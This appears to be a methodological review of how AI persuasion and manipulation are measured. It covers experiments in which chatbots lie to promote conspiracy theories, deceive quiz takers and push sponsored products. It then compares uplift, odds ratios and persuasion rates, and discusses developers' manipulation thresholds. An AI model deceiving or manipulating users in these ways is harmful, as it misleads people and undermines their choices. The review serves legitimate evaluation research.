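In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the content of the AI's answers similar while changing the framing. Their 120 participants read plain answers and versions that added, for example, urgency or an appeal to authority. On an index from 0 to 1, "behavioural vulnerability" averaged 0.22 for plain answers and between 0.46 and 0.58 for the four kinds of manipulative framing. Matching the content is a good idea, but the index combines compliance with trust and emotional reactions. The index can't be converted into uplift, because an emotional message could raise it without changing anyone's choice.

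### Forbidding false claims

Lying is easier to define than manipulation, and researchers can test its effect by telling an AI not to lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory and could lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. The restriction made little difference when the AI argued against the theory, with belief falling by 12.9 points without it and 11.0 with it.

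Only part of the 7-point drop reflects the value of lying. Under the restriction, the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it ended up arguing against it, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, or 64% of the original effect. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4 points of the drop, and failures to argue for the theory account for most of the rest. This split is approximate, partly because the AI may have refused to argue for the least plausible theories. Costello and colleagues also recruited separate samples for the two versions, so participants weren't randomly assigned between them.

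Restricting the AI reduced the share of its checkable claims that were false from 22.8% to 5.9%, but it could still select suggestive facts and leave out context, so it was not an honest advocate. The experiment therefore measures the effect of restricting false claims, with some manipulation present in both conditions.

### When a changed choice is a harmful one

An AI can steer a person's choice without leaving them worse off. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when an AI had instructions to promote it, compared with 26.8% when a chatbot only listed sponsored products first. The persuasion changed many purchases, but a sponsored product may suit the buyer as well as the one they would otherwise have chosen. Measuring the harm would require evidence that the sponsored product was more expensive, lower in quality or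 a worse fit.

The same applies to the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. In the British and American versions, the stable fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25%. Neither is the wrong choice for everyone. Suppose the AI promotes the riskier fund to 100 people, and it is a bad choice for the 40 who will need their money soon. If the AI moves 4 of those 40 and 24 of the other 60 to the riskier fund, the uplift is 28 points and 4 people are worse off. If it moves 24 of the 40 and 4 of the 60, the uplift is the same but 24 people are worse off.

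Questions with a verifiable answer avoid this difficulty. The quiz experiment with paid persuaders and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) both use them. In the latter, the AI must defend its assigned answer whether or not it is correct, and may lie. When the assigned answer is wrong, every additional person who chooses it has made a mistake, so the uplift equals the increase in errors. However, participants usually have little at stake, and people may be more careful when deciding about their savings than when answering a trivia question.

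Sabour and colleagues described a shopper's needs and budget, which made one product clearly the best. The best choice in their emotional scenarios is more debatable. Research links active problem-solving to better mental health than venting, but problem-solving may not be the best response for every person in every conflict.

An experiment can show that an AI increased support for high-speed rail, but not that the new supporters are mistaken, because contested political questions have no established correct answer. Researchers can still check whether people came to believe false claims in the process. Costello and colleagues checked the conspiracy theories in their study and classified 91% as false, so most of the belief their AI created was probably mistaken.

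A false belief doesn't always lead to a harmful act, either. In another of their experiments, three newer models that argued for conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. The share of people who said they would post in support of the theory rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant.

### Manipulation that changes no choice

Some people object that manipulation is wrong whether or not it works. Akbulut and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Robert Noggle, distinguish "outcome harm", such as a bad purchase, from "process harm". They say manipulation always causes process harm because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to hurry a customer who was going to buy anyway. She loses no money, but the chatbot has still tried to steer her instead of giving her the facts she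 deserves.

Uplift can't measure this kind of wrong because it leaves out people who would have made the target choice anyway and people who recognized the lies, even though the AI may have manipulated all of them. The objection also applies when the target is good for the person. When a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues classified 11.8% of its checkable claims as false. Its listeners' beliefs probably became more accurate on average, but it misled some of them.

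The alternative is to judge manipulation by its results. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach by banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The case for this is that a failed attempt leaves a person's money and opinions unchanged, and that a ban on every exaggeration would be hard to enforce. The disagreement is about whether being manipulated is bad for someone in itself, which measuring choices cannot settle.

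The two views can lead to different assessments of the same AI. In the public-policy experiments, the share of responses with manipulative cues more than tripled when the AI was instructed to manipulate people, but only about 3 more people in 100 flipped their beliefs. Someone who cares only about outcomes might see a small problem, while someone who cares about how the AI treats people would see a large one.

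Akbulut and colleagues add that counting attempts is practical because developers can measure a model's behaviour before releasing it. But attempts and outcomes did not consistently rise and fall together in these experiments, so attempts are not a reliable substitute for outcomes. A developer that wants to address both kinds of harm therefore has to report the cue rate and the uplift separately.

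## Comparing results across studies and models

One study finds that an AI raised the share of people making a harmful choice by 15 percentage points, and another finds a 10-point rise with a different AI. The two AIs can be ranked by these figures only if the studies match in almost every other way. The AIs must argue for the same target, because people are easier to move on some questions than on others, and both studies must use the same comparison condition. The participants should be similar, spend about as long with the AI and answer the final question after the same delay. If the baselines still differ, the comparison also needs an effect measure that stays the same when only the baseline changes.

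Velez and colleagues measured how much an openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved opinion in two samples. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations in their field study. In a separate experiment on the recruitment platform Prolific, it was 0.56 when the chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5. These estimates were 1.6 and 2.3 times the one from the field study, although the policy and the researchers were the same. Someone who saw only one figure from each study might have attributed the whole difference to the model.

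Measuring effects at different times can mislead in the same way. In their earlier trial on social media, the one-sided chatbot's effect on opinion was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. Comparing one AI's immediate effect with another's after three weeks would make the second look weaker even if the two were identical.

Results can also differ between countries. Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in Britain and the United States and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, these tests combined the experimental conditions within each country, so they compared how often people made the target choice and don't show whether the AI's uplift differed.

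### One effect at different baselines

In the investment example, the AI raised the share of buyers from 30% to 45%. If the same AI talks to a group in which 60% would buy without it, the predicted share of buyers depends on which measure of the AI's effect stays constant.

| Measure held constant | Value | Baseline 10% | Baseline 60% | Baseline 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 15 points | 25% | 75% | 95% |
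| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 15% | 90% | 120% |
| Odds ratio | 1.91 | 17.5% | 74% | 88% |
| Persuasion rate | 21% | 29% | 69% | 84% |

At a baseline of 60%, the predicted uplift ranges from 9 to 30 percentage points, depending on the measure used. At 10%, the persuasion rate predicts the largest uplift and the risk ratio the smallest. At 80%, the risk ratio predicts that more than 100% of people will buy, which is impossible.

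The choice of measure can also affect which of two AIs looks stronger. Suppose a different AI raises the share of buyers from 60% to 72% in the second population. Its risk difference (12 points), risk ratio (1.2) and odds ratio (1.71) are all lower than the first AI's, but its persuasion rate is higher, at 30%.

Medicine has a convention for handling this problem, but persuasion research does not. Huitfeldt notes that under both the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, which many doctors use to interpret trials, clinicians should combine a patient's own baseline risk with the risk ratio from a study.

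### What would keep each measure constant

Each row of the table would be right if people responded to the AI in a particular way.

A constant risk difference fits two populations that each have 15 persuadable people in every 100. The other 85 have already made up their minds. In one population, 30 of them will buy and 55 won't, while in the other, 60 will buy and 25 won't.

A constant risk ratio fits when an AI removes an obstacle. Suppose a third of the people who want to buy the fund can't work out how unless the AI shows them. In the first population, 45 people in 100 want it, but only 30 manage to buy it unaided. In the second, 90 want it and 60 manage. The AI lets everyone who wants the fund buy it, which multiplies purchases by 1.5 in both populations.

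A constant odds ratio makes sense if people weigh up the evidence and the AI adds the same weight to one side for everyone. The people within each population must also start with similar chances of buying, because a mixed group's odds ratio generally isn't the average of its members' odds ratios.

A constant persuasion rate is consistent with 21% of people doing whatever the AI recommends, if those people would be as likely as anyone else to buy without the AI.

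### The dispute over which measure carries over

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, defend the persuasion rate for treatments that make an outcome more common. They use the survival ratio, which is the share of treated people without the outcome divided by the same share among untreated people. This ratio equals one minus the persuasion rate, so if one is constant, the other is too.

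Their main example is a severe allergic reaction to penicillin. Suppose penicillin triggers the reaction in people with a certain gene, and the gene is equally common in two countries and unrelated to other causes of such reactions. Then, among people who would otherwise have had no reaction, penicillin will cause one in the same share in both countries, however common reactions are in each. For the risk ratio to be the same in both countries instead, some people would need a much stranger trait that protects them from every allergic reaction as long as they never take penicillin.

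The choice of effect measure can greatly change a prediction. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which a Covid-19 vaccine was associated with 3.2 times the usual risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. If the risk ratio is constant, vaccination would raise a patient's risk from 1% to 3.2%, or 2,200 extra cases per 100,000 such patients. If the survival ratio is constant instead, the risk would rise to 1.003%, or about 3 extra cases per 100,000.

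Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, favour the risk difference, but they start from a different question, which is how much a researcher must know about a new population to predict a treatment's effect there. With the risk difference, the researcher can average the subgroup effects, weighted by each subgroup's size in the new population. This requires data only on characteristics that change the effect and differ between the populations. Other measures generally also require data on characteristics that change only the baseline. In one of their simulations, four of the six characteristics that influenced the outcome differed between the populations. Predicting the risk difference required data on two of those four, while predicting the other measures required data on all four.

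This advantage depends on the effect in percentage points being unrelated to the baseline. That can't always be true for a yes-or-no outcome, since an AI can't add 15 points to a rate of 95%. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using Huitfeldt's earlier example of a trial of Russian roulette. The game kills one in six of the players who would not otherwise have died during the trial. If no players would otherwise have died, it adds 16.7 deaths per 100 players. If 60 in 100 would have died anyway, it adds 6.7. The risk difference changes, while the survival ratio is five sixths in both cases. Here, using the risk difference requires as much information as using the other measures.

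The two papers therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Both accept that the right measure depends on how the treatment works, and Colnet and colleagues derive the same rule as Huitfeldt and colleagues for treatments that can cause the outcome but never prevent it. They differ on what to assume when the mechanism is unknown.

Neither paper offers much support for the odds ratio. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that having the same mix of susceptible people in two groups isn't enough to keep it constant, because of the non-collapsibility seen earlier with the trusting and sceptical participants. If an AI has an odds ratio of 1.91 in two equally large populations with baselines of 30% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.80 when they are combined, even though the mix of susceptible people is the same. By contrast, if the persuasion rate is 21% in both populations, it is also 21%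 in the combined population.

An AI can only win over people who weren't already going to make the target choice, just as Russian roulette can only kill people who would otherwise have survived. This favours the persuasion rate as a measure. But the argument of Huitfeldt and colleagues also requires susceptibility to be unrelated to what people would have done anyway, which is doubtful for persuasion. Someone who almost bought an investment unaided is probably easier to convince than someone who never considered it.

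### Whether persuasion data have tested the measures

A direct test would use the same AI, target and comparison condition in groups with very different baselines. The available data can only partly substitute for such a test.

Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings about AI persuasion reduced its effect on attitudes and beliefs. The reduction held whether it was expressed as a percentage or in points (2.06, with an interval from 0.73 to 3.40), but this doesn't show which scale would predict the effect in a new population. The study measured ratings rather than yes-or-no choices, so it doesn't compare the four measures in the table.

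In the Google DeepMind experiments, the baseline share of people who flipped their belief after reading the cards was 31% in public policy, 35% in finance and 46% in health. In the same order, the manipulative AI's persuasion rates were 26%, 46% and 16%, and its risk differences were 18, 30 and 9 points. No measure stayed constant across the domains, but the topics and cards differed along with the baselines, so we can't separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of the topic.

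The quiz experiment allows a closer, though still rough, test. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 points across all the questions, but by only 10.9 points when Liu and colleagues left out the 12 that more than 90% of people had answered correctly alone. Those 12 easy questions made up two ninths of the pool, so deception must have lowered accuracy much more on them than on the others. If about 5% of people got them wrong alone, working backwards gives approximately these results.

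| | Easy questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, alone → with Claude | 5% → 33% | 37% → 48% |
| Risk difference | 28 points | 11 points |
| Risk ratio | 7 | 1.3 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 1.6 |
| Persuasion rate | 29% | 17% |

The persuasion rate changed least, but it still fell by about two fifths. The easy questions may also have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues selected them using the control group's answers, which makes their baseline error look lower than it was. The comparison is slight evidence in favour of the persuasion rate and a good reason not to rely on any measure when the baselines are far apart.

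### Claude and DeepSeek on different quizzes

In the follow-up to the quiz experiment, DeepSeek v3's deception cut accuracy by 17.5 points, compared with 15.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original. DeepSeek's effect was also larger on the other measures.

| Deceptive persuasion | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, alone → with the AI | 29.8% → 44.9% | 24.7% → 42.2% |
| Risk difference | 15.1 points | 17.5 points |
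| Risk ratio | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| Odds ratio | 1.92 | 2.23 |
| Persuasion rate | 21.5% | 23.2% |

DeepSeek ranks ahead of Claude on each measure, but no measure can correct for a difference in the questions asked. DeepSeek was tested in the follow-up, which had no forecasting questions, the type on which Claude's deception had been least effective. Without those questions, Claude's deception cut accuracy by about 19 points, more than DeepSeek's did, so the ranking depends on whether Claude's score includes them.

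Liu and colleagues randomly assigned about two thirds of the follow-up's participants to DeepSeek and the rest to take the quiz alone, so no persuader appeared in both experiments. If the follow-up had also included Claude, which the first experiment used, the researchers could have compared the two models directly on the new questions.

### A benchmark that randomly assigns models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models within the same experiments. They recruited 12,988 Americans on Prolific in August 2025 and 6,157 in November, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot or a control group. The control group watched an unrelated video or, in some cases, saw a blank page. The median conversation had seven turns.

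One issue was whether immigrants living in the country illegally should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The other was whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. In August, the chatbots argued for tuition eligibility and against the higher minimum wage, whatever the participant thought. In November, they always argued against the participant's view. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and the researchers also converted these ratings into a yes-or-no outcome.

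The table shows the uplift over the control group, in percentage points, for the two positions that the chatbots defended in both experiments.

| Model | Experiment | For the tuition policy | Against the minimum wage rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | August | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 31.4 | 16.2 |
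| Gemini 3 | November | 25.2 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5 | November | 22.5 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4 | November | 19.1 | 10.2 |

Uplift depended more on the topic and the direction of the argument than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's uplift was 31.4 points when it argued for the tuition policy and 7.1 when it argued against it, a gap of 24 points. Among models arguing for the same position in November, the best and worst differed by 4 to 12 points. Comparing two studies that each tested one model on a different issue would therefore mostly show the difference between the issues.

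Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so the other models can be compared by their leads over it. Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok by 3.6 points on tuition and 3.2 on the minimum wage, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, led it by 12.3 and 6.0. This suggests that the newer model was more persuasive, at least on tuition, where the increase is larger than chance would usually produce. Uplift averaged over all the positions doesn't show this difference, because it was about 19 points for both models. The comparison with Grok assumes that the models' leads would have been the same with August's participants, who included people who already agreed with the chatbot.

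The instructions also affected the ranking. Half of the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half had instructions to rely on information. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of November's models with the plain instruction, with an uplift of 20.4 points, but the least persuasive with the information instruction, at 11.0. Even when every model gets the same instruction, the comparison can favour whichever model that instruction suits. A developer worried about misuse would want to know each model's result with the instructions that work best for it.

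The outcome scale also affected which model came out ahead. In August, Grok was more persuasive than GPT-4.1 against the minimum wage rise on the yes-or-no outcome, but less persuasive on the five-point scale. A move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" doesn't change the yes-or-no outcome but counts as a full step on the five-point scale.

Chen and colleagues also wanted to compare the chatbots with a campaign advert against the minimum wage rise, but a technical fault had replaced the advert with the blank page, so they used an uplift of 9.7 points from their earlier study. The earlier participants differed slightly from the new ones in age, politics and other characteristics, so the researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the new sample. This reduced the advert's uplift to 5.9 points. The chatbots' average uplift was 13.6 points, so the adjustment nearly doubled their lead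 over the advert, from 3.9 points to 7.7. A comparison between studies can depend this heavily on an adjustment even when the same team ran both studies with nearly identical methods.

### Averages across many studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuasion, from 7 studies with 17,422 participants, into an average. The average difference, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.02. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The published p-value of 0.53 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.08.

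Hölbling and colleagues also found an I² of 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. Their average therefore doesn't prove that AI and humans are equally persuasive, and it is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular AI is. The models ranged from GPT-3 writing a single message to Claude 3.7 Sonnet holding a conversation, and the human comparisons included people paid to persuade quiz takers, debate opponents and campaign videos.

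The outcomes also varied. Most were attitudes measured on a scale, one was the raw success rate from the quiz experiment, and two were ratings of how effective a message seemed. An AI could score well on those ratings without changing anyone's mind.

In Hölbling and colleagues' analysis, the type of model, the subject and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message accounted for 82% of the variation when combined. With only 12 results, however, a statistical model with several factors can fit the data closely by chance. The factors also overlapped, since every Claude model in the data held conversations and every GPT-3 model wrote single messages. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average predates the experiments in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters.

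A narrower meta-analysis is easier to interpret. The AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg (2026), collects randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that, across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. These trials at least all tested whether AI could reduce the same type of belief.

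Velez and colleagues contrast this figure with their own result, in which a covert chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. The two results differ in topic, conversation length and the delay before the final questions. The open conversation in their own study is a better comparison because it involved the same policy and the same population.

### Converting between scales

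Researchers divide effects by the standard deviation to compare results from different rating scales. But the standard deviation depends on how varied the participants are, which has nothing to do with the AI. The open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and the participants' standard deviation was about 1.4 points, so the standardized effect was 0.36. If the participants had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same movement would have given a standardized effect of 0.49.

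The standardized effect in the quiz experiment also depends on which standard deviation is used. Across all the questions, Liu and colleagues found raw success rates of 67.5% for Claude and 59.9% for humans, a difference of 7.6 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of each quiz taker's average over ten questions, about 20 points, gives an effect of 0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no answer, about 48 points, gives 0.16. A meta-analyst could reasonably use either figure, though the first is more than twice the second. The first would also be larger if the quiz were longer, because averages over more questions vary less.

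Odds ratios can also be converted into standard deviations:

standardised effect ≈ logarithm of the odds ratio × 0.55

The formula assumes that each yes-or-no answer comes from an underlying opinion that follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, and that people say yes when it passes a threshold. For the quiz, the odds ratio of 1.39 converts to 0.18, close to the figure for single answers. The formula puts results in the same units, but it doesn't make studies with different questions or comparison conditions any easier to compare.

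Changing the scale can also change how many times stronger one kind of persuasion looks than another. Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation had about 10 times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion when measured in standard deviations (0.36 against 0.034), but 21 times the effect when measured in percentage points (21 against 1).

The percentages come from treating one of the three survey questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. A small shift of opinion changes a vote only if it moves someone between supporting and not supporting the policy, so the two ratios needn't match. However, the data don't show that they really differ. The covert effect on the vote could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and if it were 2.1 points, the open conversation would be 10 times as effective on this scale too.

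A ratio is unstable when its denominator could be zero. The difference between the two groups is much better established than the ratio. When Velez and colleagues compared the groups directly after their final conversations, the openly persuaded group had moved 0.31 standard deviations further (interval 0.24 to 0.37).

### Developers' thresholds

AI developers make a similar comparison when they test whether a new model is more manipulative than the last. Google DeepMind, for example, checks its models' odds ratios against alert thresholds. Akbulut and colleagues found a maximum odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the model card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives a maximum of 3.6.

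This doesn't show that the newer model is less manipulative. The odds ratio of 4.76 comes from the finance experiment, where very few people strengthened their preference after reading the cards. If a later test used more persuasive cards, different participants or another mix of countries, the ratio would change even if the model had not.

The maximum is also a poor summary because it tends to be the estimate most inflated by chance. Suppose a model has a true odds ratio of 2 on each of 12 outcomes. The largest of the 12 estimates would typically be around 2.5 with about 500 people in each group, and around 3.2 with 100. A developer that ran a smaller study or measured more outcomes would tend to report a higher maximum for the same model.

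An odds-ratio threshold can also treat similar effects differently. In the finance experiment, the manipulative AI's uplifts were 32 points for strengthened preferences and 30 for reversed ones, but the odds ratios were 4.76 and 3.44. A threshold of 4 would flag only the first.

The odds ratios are comparable between releases only if the developer keeps the tasks, cards and recruitment the same and the card group makes the target choice about as often each time. It is safer to retest the old model alongside the new one, with participants randomly assigned between them. A threshold for the number of additional harmful choices, at a stated baseline, would also fit Google DeepMind's concern with additional harm better than an odds ratio does.

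### How many people and how many questions

Differences between models are usually smaller than the effect of a single model, so they take more participants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting an uplift from 30% to 35% requires 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.21) ÷ 0.05², or about 1,400 people per group. Separating two models with target-choice rates of 42% and 45% requires about 4,300 per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

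The benchmark by Chen and colleagues had about 1,000 people per model on each issue in August and about 600 in November. It could not reliably distinguish models a point or two apart, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. But a ranking that recurs across comparisons is stronger evidence than any single comparison. Grok was the weakest model on most measures in August and came last for all four positions in November. If the models were equally persuasive, Grok would have had only about a 1 in 256 chance of coming last for all four.

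These calculations treat every answer as independent, which is wrong when each person answers several questions. In the quiz experiment, 354 people talked to Claude and each faced about five deceptive attempts, giving roughly 1,770 answers. If these were independent, the raw success rate would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. But some people were much more trusting than others, so a person's answers tended to go the same way. Calculating the standard error from the variation between people gives 1.7 points, the same as for about 870 independent answers. Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake by analysing one average per person.

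Testing only a few questions also makes estimates uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average uplift in the November benchmark was 18.7 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 28.6. The interval is wide mainly because the model's effect varied between the four combinations of issue and direction, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Four combinations give a standard error of about 10 ÷ √4 = 5 points, close to the published 5.1. Adding even a million participants on the same two issues would barely reduce the standard error, while testing 25 combinations would reduce it to about 2 points.

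A laboratory needs many topics to measure how persuasive a model is in general, because persuasiveness varies by topic. It can rank two models with fewer, because both are tested on the same topics and much of that variation cancels out. Some remains, since a model may be unusually persuasive on one issue, so the analysis should allow the gap between the models to vary by topic.

### What to publish

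Most of these problems are easier to deal with if researchers publish counts for every group, as in this invented example.

| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Talked to the AI | 900 | 0 |
| Answered the final question | 950 | 990 |
| Made the target choice | 428 | 297 |

A reader can use these eight numbers to calculate a baseline of 30%, an uplift of 15 points, an odds ratio of 1.91 and a persuasion rate of 21.5%. With take-up of 90%, the complier average causal effect is about 17 points, if the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed. The reader can use the dropout figures to see how far the result depends on that assumption. A reader given only the odds ratio of 1.91 could not calculate any of the other measures.

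Studies should report the counts separately for each target, topic and model version. For questions asked before and after the conversation, a table of first answers against final answers shows how many people changed their answers in each direction. Studies that use rating scales should give each group's average and standard deviation in the original units, so that others can choose how to standardise the results.

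Researchers should also release the prompts and the exact text of any cards or articles, because another team can't recreate the comparison condition without them. Anonymised data with one row per answer, labelled by person and question, would let others account for clustering by both. If privacy concerns prevent this, researchers can publish standard errors that account for this clustering.
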